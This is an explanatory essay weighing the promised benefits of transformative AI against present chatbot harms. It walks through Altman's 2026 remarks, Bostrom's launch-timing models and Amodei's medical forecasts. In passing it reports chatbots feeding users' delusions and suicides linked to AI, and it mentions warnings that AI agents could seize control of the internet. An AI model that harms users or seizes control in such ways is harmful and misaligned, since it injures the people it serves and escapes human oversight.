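# Whether the Benefits of Transformative AI Outweigh the Harms of Today's Chatbots

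## The claim and the comparisons it combines

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are conversational programs that companies build on language models and offer to the public. The same companies are trying to build far more capable systems, which they expect to speed up science, cure diseases and make the world richer. Some of their leaders and some philosophers argue that these benefits are large enough to justify the harms that AI does along the way. Critics reply that the harms have already happened while most of the benefits are forecasts, that small harms may add up to large ones, and that the people harmed were never asked for their consent.

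Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made the argument unusually directly in an interview that Politico published on October 4, 2026. Asked how OpenAI's view of AI rules differed from that of its rival Anthropic, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, 2026). He would not take a deal that guaranteed no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural implies a ratio of at least a hundred to one.

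Altman also set limits. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, he was not arguing for a free-for-all and supports tough regulation in some areas. He thinks society should accept "bounded risks" that it understands and refuse catastrophic ones, such as "a serious loss of control to AI", an example quoted by Sunil (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*. Three weeks earlier, Altman had said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning a convincing argument that people can monitor and control it.

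*How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of principles from OpenAI, sorts the failures of AI into human misuse, misaligned AI (systems that act against human values or intentions) and disruption of society. Most of the bad things on Altman's list, such as hacks and scams, are misuse, in which one person uses the technology against another. But a chatbot that feeds a user's delusion harms the person using it, who may have intended nothing bad, so we learn little about such a case from a ratio of good uses to bad ones. The ratio also has to weight uses by how much they matter, since a thousand well-drafted emails do not obviously balance one death.

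### Earlier versions of the claim

OpenAI set out the reasoning in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and wrote that AGI could increase abundance and extend scientific knowledge but also carried serious risks of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. It thought the upside was so great that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop development forever. Someone could accept that conclusion and still want a ten-year pause or strict rules for chatbots. OpenAI went further and recommended releasing stronger systems step by step, so that people can adapt while the stakes are fairly low. It added that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted, for instance because releases helped malicious actors or sped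 up an unsafe race.

Altman made a different claim to a US Senate committee that year, testifying that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already deployed "vastly outweigh the risks", as quoted by CMSWire. The claim did not rely on AGI. A month later, he told a technology conference that the benefits of AI outweigh the costs, and named medicine, science, education and an end to poverty among those benefits, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ‘most important step yet’* (2023). He also conceded there that AI "could go wrong" in many ways.

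In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On a podcast that year, according to Capital Brief, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". By November 2025 his emphasis had moved to a remedy. Axios's *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025) reported that he hoped there would be "way more good AI" to counteract the bad. In the 2026 interview he is still optimistic but says more plainly that some bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience", as quoted in TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026).

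### Terms

People in the field disagree about what AGI means and even about whether it has arrived. Altman accepted Fortune's working definition, AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work, but warned against focusing too much on it. His co-founder Greg Brockman had just greeted OpenAI's Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era". "Transformative AI" is a clearer term, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on AI's effects, so a very capable model counts as transformative only once medicine, work and incomes have changed on that scale.

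The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that building a system has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 units and a 10% chance of a disaster with a loss of 500. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the gamble looks good. If the loss is 1,000 instead, the expected value falls to −10, even though the probability of success is the same. Net benefit means benefits minus harms, and for transformative AI the harms have to include the risk of catastrophe, because that risk can make the result negative.

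Most real decisions are about a marginal effect, which is the difference the decision makes, rather than the total value of a technology. For an age check on a chatbot, the marginal effect is the harm the check prevents, minus any expense, inconvenience or delay it causes.

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing successively stronger systems to the public so that the company and society can learn from each one. OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now regards AI progress as continuous, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that this account tips the company towards releasing a model unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. His objection concerns the burden of proof,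 and a person can share it while agreeing that developers learn a good deal from real users.

### Four questions

The claim that AI's benefits justify its harms runs together four questions, and a person can answer yes to some and no to others:

1. Do today's chatbots do more good than harm?
2. Is the net benefit of transformative AI positive, once its own catastrophic risks count against it?
3. Is that benefit larger than the harms of chatbots?
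4. Must people accept those harms to get the benefit?

In his Senate testimony, Altman claimed only that chatbots already do more good than harm. If that is true, their makers can defend them without appealing to the benefits of future AI, although a few people may still be severely harmed. If it is false, the defence has to rest on those future benefits.

The future effects of AI may be bad. Altman excludes catastrophe from the bargain by saying that the world should not accept it, but this does not establish how likely a catastrophe is once development goes ahead. He has said that no lab has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and Sunil reports that he would consider a 10% risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable. Some risk therefore remains whatever anyone intends, and formal models are used to estimate how much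 would be worth accepting. In one such model, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures costs and benefits in life expectancy.

If the net benefit of transformative AI turns out to be positive and large, it very probably exceeds the harms of chatbots, because ending poverty or most disease would outweigh almost anything a chatbot has done so far. People are most easily persuaded by this part of the argument, but it resolves the least, because hardly anyone has to choose between all the future benefits of AI and an end to all chatbot harm.

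Suppose a heart drug saves 1,000 lives a year, but a dye in the tablet's coating causes an allergic reaction that kills ten patients a year. The drug's benefit exceeds its harm by a hundred to one, yet patients have no reason to accept the ten deaths if the manufacturer can simply leave out the dye. The ratio compares the drug with no drug, whereas the manufacturer is choosing between two versions of the same drug.

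Changing the coating could do more harm than good if it interrupted production. If the manufacturer had to stop production for a month to make the change, about 83 people would die without the drug, and it would take more than eight years of avoided reactions to make up for those deaths. And if the active ingredient caused the reaction, the manufacturer couldn't remove the cause without losing the drug's benefit.

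Defenders of wide release can make a serious argument from the risk of delay. Suppose transformative AI is worth a million units and chatbots do 100 units of harm. A safeguard that removed all the harm but lowered the chance of transformative AI by 0.1 percentage points would do more harm than good, because the expected loss would be 1,000 units. The larger the promised benefit, the greater the loss from any reduction in its chance. But the argument works only if the safeguard does lower that chance, and the size of the benefit is no evidence that it does. Showing a crisis line's number to a suicidal user does not obviously slow cancer research. Holding back a whole model might, since the developer would lose revenue and the experience of seeing how people use it. A safeguard could even raise the chance of a good outcome, in which case the same arithmetic would strongly favour it.

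The drug example is too favorable to the claim in one respect, because the same tablet causes both the harm and the benefit. A chatbot on sale today is usually a different system from the one its maker expects to transform medicine, and the two can be connected only through money, data, experience or public adaptation.

OpenAI conceded part of this in 2025, when it wrote that some disruptive effects of AI are inseparable from progress, that others "can be managed well", that some may be unavoidable, and that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide on the trade-offs. Altman was less careful in his interview. He compared wide access with a world with zero scams and zero hacks, and with a single laboratory keeping the technology to itself. Most safeguards proposed for chatbots would lead to neither outcome.

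### Who disagrees, and about what

Developers who favour wide release expect most uses of AI to be good and distrust anyone who would ration it. OpenAI argued in 2023 that broad access leads to more benefits, better research and decentralised power. Altman told Politico that he understood people who think one lab should hold the technology and share out the gains, but he called that arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off". These developers accept some rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in August 2026 OpenAI backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control of a model, and asked for the law to cover monitoring during development too.

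Others would slow the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026. He warned that without more time to work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He has also proposed a regulator, modeled on the US aviation authority, with the power to block or reverse releases. Anthropic sells its own chatbot, Claude, and does not oppose the technology itself. Its spokesperson said in reply to Altman that the rules it proposes would apply only to frontier models, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (2026).

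The two companies' positions are closer than they sound in the interview. Altman backed Amodei's call and wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". This matters for the argument from delay because Altman already accepts delaying the benefits somewhat to lower risk. He disagrees with people who take a stricter view about how much delay to accept and which risks justify it.

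Critics who focus on present harms doubt that the exchange is fair. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime sceptic of the industry, paraphrased Altman as saying "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". *Altman to humanity* (2026), published on the nonprofit Post Carbon Institute's site Resilience, objects that the industry relies much more on what AI will supposedly do than on what it does now. TechSpot lists job losses, pollution from data centers, copyright infringement and a decline in critical thinking, and describes many of the concrete benefits as small and experimental. That description understated the benefits even when TechSpot published it, because a month earlier an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But the critics are right that the promises about disease and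 poverty remain unfulfilled.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, rejected the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should decide for everyone else how much harm is tolerable, an objection that would stand even if Altman's ratio were correct. The week before, his state had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party.

For people who worry most about extinction, chatbot harms matter little in the comparison. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by rushing towards systems that might improve themselves. If the risk is as high as such people fear, transformative AI has a negative net benefit, so it cannot outweigh the harms of chatbots. They have sometimes disagreed with critics of present harms. The Star reported in 2023 that some researchers considered talk of doomsday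 a distraction from algorithmic bias, racism and disinformation. The two groups can still oppose the same chatbot release, one because it harms users and the other because its revenue helps pay for further research.

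## Formal models of when advanced AI is worth its risks

Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how large a risk of catastrophe the benefits of transformative AI would justify. Their models weigh the gain if the technology goes well against the chance that it kills everyone, and some add what is lost by waiting until it is safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) contains the most detailed models. It compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a healthy person has no reason to play it, whereas everyone now alive will eventually die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

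### Whose lives count

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The basic idea, as Arrhenius (2009) puts it in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. An impersonal view also counts people who might or might not come to exist.

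If nobody could have children any more, but everyone now alive would have a long and happy life, this could be an enormous loss on an impersonal view, because billions of good lives would never happen. On a strict person-affecting view, only the effects on people now alive matter, such as their sadness at having no children. Some theorists like the person-affecting view because it seems to avoid awkward results, such as the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. But Arrhenius notes that the view also has severe critics.

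Whether advanced AI is worth its risks depends heavily on whose lives count. If only existing people count, human extinction is about as bad as eight billion separate early deaths, and a good enough chance of much longer lives can make up for the risk of it. If future people count too, extinction is worse because it also takes away everything they would have had.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom begins by comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

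If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. At a 96% risk that everybody dies immediately, for example, the expected remaining life is 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is 16 years more than without the launch.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are weights for the quality of life before and after. A constant death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, launching is worth (1 − x)·q₁/m₁, and the condition says that the second amount is larger.

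If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold falls from 97% to 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure assumes that there is a cure for ageing and that everyone gets it. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%, even though the other nine would have risked their lives without gaining any life expectancy.

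The model also allows for only one kind of failure. Some readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, pointed out that the people who control a powerful AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch gave people 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would fall to 49%.

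### The best time to launch

Besides launching now or never, developers can almost always launch later. In his next model, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls over time as safety research advances. Delay therefore makes the launch safer, but people continue to die while they wait.

Let P₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let λ be the rate at which research reduces it, so that the risk at time t is P₀·e^(−λt). If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, λ = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The expected remaining years of life, for a launch at time t, are

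E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀·e^(−λt))/m₁

The first term is the life that people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years that follow. At the best moment E(t) has stopped rising and has not yet begun to fall, so its derivative is zero. Taking the derivative and dividing out the common factor e^(−m₀t)/m₁ gives

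m₁ − m₀ + (m₀ + λ)·P₀·e^(−λt) = 0

so the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

If the risk is already below P*, waiting only shortens life expectancy. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and λ = 0.105, P* is 18.6%. A starting risk of 50% takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 ≈ 9.4 years to fall to that level, which agrees with Bostrom's table.

Writing the condition as λP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁ shows why. The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. The right side is the chance that a person dies during that year and misses a launch that would have worked, less a small correction for the year of life enjoyed while waiting. When the risk is 50%, the left side is about five percentage points and the right side is about one, so waiting is well worth it. After about nine years, both sides are about two points.

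Waiting 9.4 years raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. By then, 21% of the people alive at the start have died, and the launch still has a nearly 20% chance of killing everyone still alive. The table below gives the best waiting time for other starting risks and rates of progress.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 31.4 years |
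| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table mistakenly lists 14.3 years instead of 31.4. A LessWrong reader noticed the error when re-running the model, and the formula confirms the correction.

When the starting risk is high, the best wait is longest if safety research makes slow but steady progress. Faster research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while research that achieves almost nothing isn't worth waiting for. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, P* is 69%, so launching at once maximises life expectancy even when it has a 50% chance of killing everyone. These results are much more permissive than Sam Altman's public position. He calls a 10% risk unacceptable, but in this model it is low enough to launch immediately if research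 removes a tenth of the risk each year.

### How much the assumptions matter

A discount rate makes later benefits count for less. At 3%, a year of life loses about 3% of its value for each year a person has to wait for it. Bostrom's rate reflects only a preference for having good things sooner, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying before they arrive.

Discounting greatly reduces the value of the 1,400-year life, since most of it lies centuries away. At a 3% discount rate, it is worth about 33 years of life now, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. Success then multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by 1.8 instead of 35, so the go/no-go threshold drops from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, the discount rate ρ is added to the denominator, giving P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + λ), and the best wait in the main example increases from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

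A better life after the launch shortens the wait, which falls to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good as it is now. A higher discount rate can then shorten the wait too, because an impatient person does not want to put off the better life. Raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality of life doubles, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same.

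Bostrom also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as a life gets longer. He uses a standard formula from economics, in which the value of x years is proportional to x^(1−γ), and takes γ = 0.26 from studies of how people value length of life. Before any discounting, a life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. The adjustment is quite mild, since someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom observes that few people would take such a gamble at 50%, even with a small bonus.

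The next table shows how these changes affect the best wait when the starting risk is 50%. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 1% of risk removed each year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
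| Extra years lose value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety research is fast, waiting three or four years before launch is about right in every row, almost regardless of values. If it is slow, the best choice ranges from launching at once to waiting for a generation, depending on values. Nobody has measured how fast research reduces the chance of extinction, so we don't know which column applies.

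The best wait also depends on the death rate. The model gives people 40 more years on average by assuming that 2.5% of them die each year from the start. The actual rate is only about 0.76% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people now alive will die several decades from now. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. With the actual rate, and everything else as in the main example, the best wait grows from nine years to about 20, or somewhat less because today's population will get older in the meantime. A smaller medical benefit also lengthens the wait, to nearly 20 years under the original rule if success gives people 60 years instead of 1,400.

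The best date also differs between people. Under the same rule, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He thinks that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off shortens the best wait for everyone.

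A larger benefit from advanced AI does not justify launching it regardless of the risk, which bears directly on the claim that AI's benefits are large enough to excuse harm along the way. With a 3% discount rate and research removing a tenth of the risk each year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34%. If the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be about three and a half years. When delay makes success more likely, a larger benefit strengthens the case for waiting as well as the case for launching soon.

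### Pausing once the system exists

In the timing model, Bostrom first assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety research advances at a steady rate. He then drops both assumptions. In Phase 1, researchers have only weaker systems to study, and progress is moderate. Phase 2 begins when a system capable of AGI exists but its makers have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can now test the system itself and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of progress that then tails off.

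In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2 and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% for five years, and then to 2%. Nearly half of the remaining risk is removed in the first 16 months. At a Phase 1 rate of 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause in Phase 2 ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years across the eight scenarios. If decision-makers can also speed up Phase 1, it is often best to do so and then pause. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry rests partly on the deaths that delay would cause and partly on the assumed burst of safety progress. If studying the finished system were no more productive than studying its predecessors, developers would have no safety reason to reach it sooner.

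Bostrom also models tests that a system can pass or fail. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but a series of failures is a strong warning. Decision-makers who are initially unsure of the danger do better if they use the results to choose when to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, because the developer can stop waiting once a system has passed enough tests. Bostrom points out that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

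Medical progress from sources other than superintelligence would make delaying superintelligence less harmful. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary death rates fall to the level that superintelligence would have achieved. With a lower discount rate, it grows to almost 15 years. A reader on LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, although he admits that it could push the best launch date back considerably. The objection is a good one, because the case for taking a large risk with superintelligence weakens if more limited AI can deliver much of the medical benefit, as some forecasters expect.

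Bostrom does not claim that governments should adopt his launch dates. Nobody controls the timing, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Regulators might add paperwork without reducing the danger, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers a late pause in which a leading developer gives up some of its head start, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he adds that the leaders are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for one.

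### Counting future people and income

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion when he took the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). By his own summary, the paper shows that even very long delays in technology can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Civilisation could last so long that a delay would sacrifice only a small part of the future that extinction would eliminate. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. That figure implies at least ten million billion future lives.

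Adapting the timing rule to the impersonal view can make the best wait much longer. On this view, a death during the wait does not end the future, because other people will be alive to enjoy it. The main danger in waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with 0.1%, and m₁ with zero, lowers P* from 18.6% to 0.9%. If the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is then about 38 years instead of nine. Bostrom notes that Binder published a model in 2021 that weighs this background danger against the one-off danger of the launch.

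The economist Charles Jones measures the benefit of AI mainly in income. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), he asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth five times what a person spends in a year, and that AI will either make everyone fifty times richer or kill them. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should accept a risk of up to 44%. If the value of extra money falls faster, so that even unlimited wealth would make a year only a fifth better than it is now, they should accept no more than about 16%, and infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 17%. If AI also doubled the time people had left,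 the limit in this second case would rise much more, from 16% to 58%. Jones likewise finds that people can tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes.

So economic growth alone is a weak reason for rich people to risk their lives, and the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine. However, Bostrom describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity already knows how to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing disaster. Faster growth could shorten this dangerous period and raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increased the risk at first.

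In "The Economics of p(doom)" (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare how scenarios ranging from human extinction to abundance would affect overall welfare. The term "p(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases a rational person would prefer not to develop transformative AI.

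### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Most of the criticism of Bostrom's 2026 paper concerns future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared its moral standpoint to that of a person who wants to avoid dying and doesn't care how many others he kills. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

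Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sound moral outlook and that it helps to study the parts separately, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this is very different from not minding extinction. Another reader defended Bostrom by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it most directly.

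A different reader worked out how much this disagreement affects the result. With a starting risk of 20% and a tenth of the remaining risk removed each year, the best wait for existing people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so a decade's delay reduces it fairly little. Even a modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to reject the eight-month wait.

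Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that he had considered concern for family and expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents. He said that AI might make the world easier to understand, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a study of existential risk, which he had set aside.

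Bostrom's answer about families works only for relatives who are already alive. People can also want to have grandchildren one day, or want their language and culture to survive, and no opposing consideration offsets these wishes. Haggstrom points out that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. Existing people hold such wishes, so even someone who accepts the person-affecting view has a reason to count them. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

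Other critics took the 97% figure as a recommendation. One noted that Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill. Under the go/no-go model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is more than 40. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk "acceptable", because it shows only that life expectancy rises and leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

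He is right about what the calculation proves, but he invited the misreading. His paper's table of thresholds is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", and he writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". A more careful reading is that 97% is an upper limit for someone who cares only about the expected length of existing people's lives, does not discount the future, is indifferent to risk and believes that success will cure ageing for everyone. Relaxing almost any of these conditions lowers the limit.

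Following the model would not delay a launch forever, because its rule is to launch once the risk falls to a set level, not after a fixed time. One reader worried that if the model gives a wait of three years today, it will give another three years when we consult it next year, and so on. But after a year of research the risk is closer to the set level, and the remaining wait is a year shorter. Bostrom does think that real decision-makers might put off a launch indefinitely, for instance if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

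### Chatbots in the models

None of these models includes the harms of chatbots. They cover only the second of the four questions, whether the net benefit of transformative AI is positive. Chatbot deaths would be easy to add to Bostrom's timing model, but they would make almost no difference. If chatbots killed 10,000 people a year, an illustrative figure, the yearly death rate would rise by about one in a million, and the best launch date in the main example would be three to four hours earlier.

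This does not mean that society should tolerate those deaths. Whether it should depends, as with the dye in the heart drug, on how much a safeguard against them would delay the launch or slow safety research. The models have no term for either effect.

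## Forecasts and results so far on the promised benefits

Bostrom's models assume a size for AI's medical benefit, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known forecast of its size. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

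### Amodei's forecast

The five to ten years in Amodei's medical forecast begin only when "powerful AI" exists. By that he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Nobody can test the forecast yet, and its deadline moves back if powerful AI comes late.

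He expects that within that period medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. He admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list and that it "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

Amodei estimates that researchers make about one major discovery a year in biology, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since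 many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at the same time. Amodei guesses that the rate of discovery would rise at least tenfold. The delay over CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because we know only in hindsight which of thousands of biological curiosities was worth following up.

Some of Amodei's predictions go further than a compressed century would. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that pace would lower them by 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Doubling the lifespan would be even harder. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but as Amodei says, this was mostly because fewer children died. Doubling it again would require slowing ageing instead. Even a lifespan of 150 is far below Bostrom's assumption. A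 33-year-old would have 117 years left instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's go/no-go model would be 66% rather than 97%.

### The bottlenecks

Amodei thinks five things would keep superior intelligence from transforming the world in days: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

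Clinical trials are the hardest of these limits to get around. Suppose it takes five years to discover a drug and another seven to test and approve it. If AI made discovery ten times faster and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 12 years to 7.5. So Amodei's forecast depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery.

Amodei expects trials to speed up because AI could produce more effective drugs. Many trials are slow because the drugs they test barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need many patients to tell its effect from chance. The number they need falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year per drug is realistic for treatments that work very well. In the example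 above, a one-year trial would bring the total down to 1.5 years.

However, the Covid vaccines were an unusually favourable case. The virus was spreading so fast that trials could show within months whether vaccinated volunteers caught it less often. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's must be tested on people who are still healthy, and researchers must then wait to see who falls ill. A stronger drug reduces the number of participants they need much more than it reduces the wait. Amodei recognises that ageing "plays out over decades" and hopes for biological markers that would show early whether a treatment works. But researchers must first establish that a marker predicts who stays healthy, which can also take long follow-up.

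Amodei is less confident that new treatments will reach patients than that they will be invented, and points out that many existing treatments have not reached everyone. He thinks it reasonable to expect perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level, and population growth would reduce it.

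In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much darker essay from January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He also wrote that sustained growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible", this time without limiting the figure to developing countries. He added in a footnote that many of the effects on society, good and bad, may come a few years after the technology does. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and fears that a few people will own so much of the new wealth that it will "break society". If that happened, high growth would be a poor measure of how much most people gain.

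In this essay, Amodei also describes AI psychosis and suicides linked to AI as "early hints" of how the technology could change human life for the worse. He does not treat cures as justifying these harms, and says developers must make sure their models act in users' long-term interests.

### Results in mathematics

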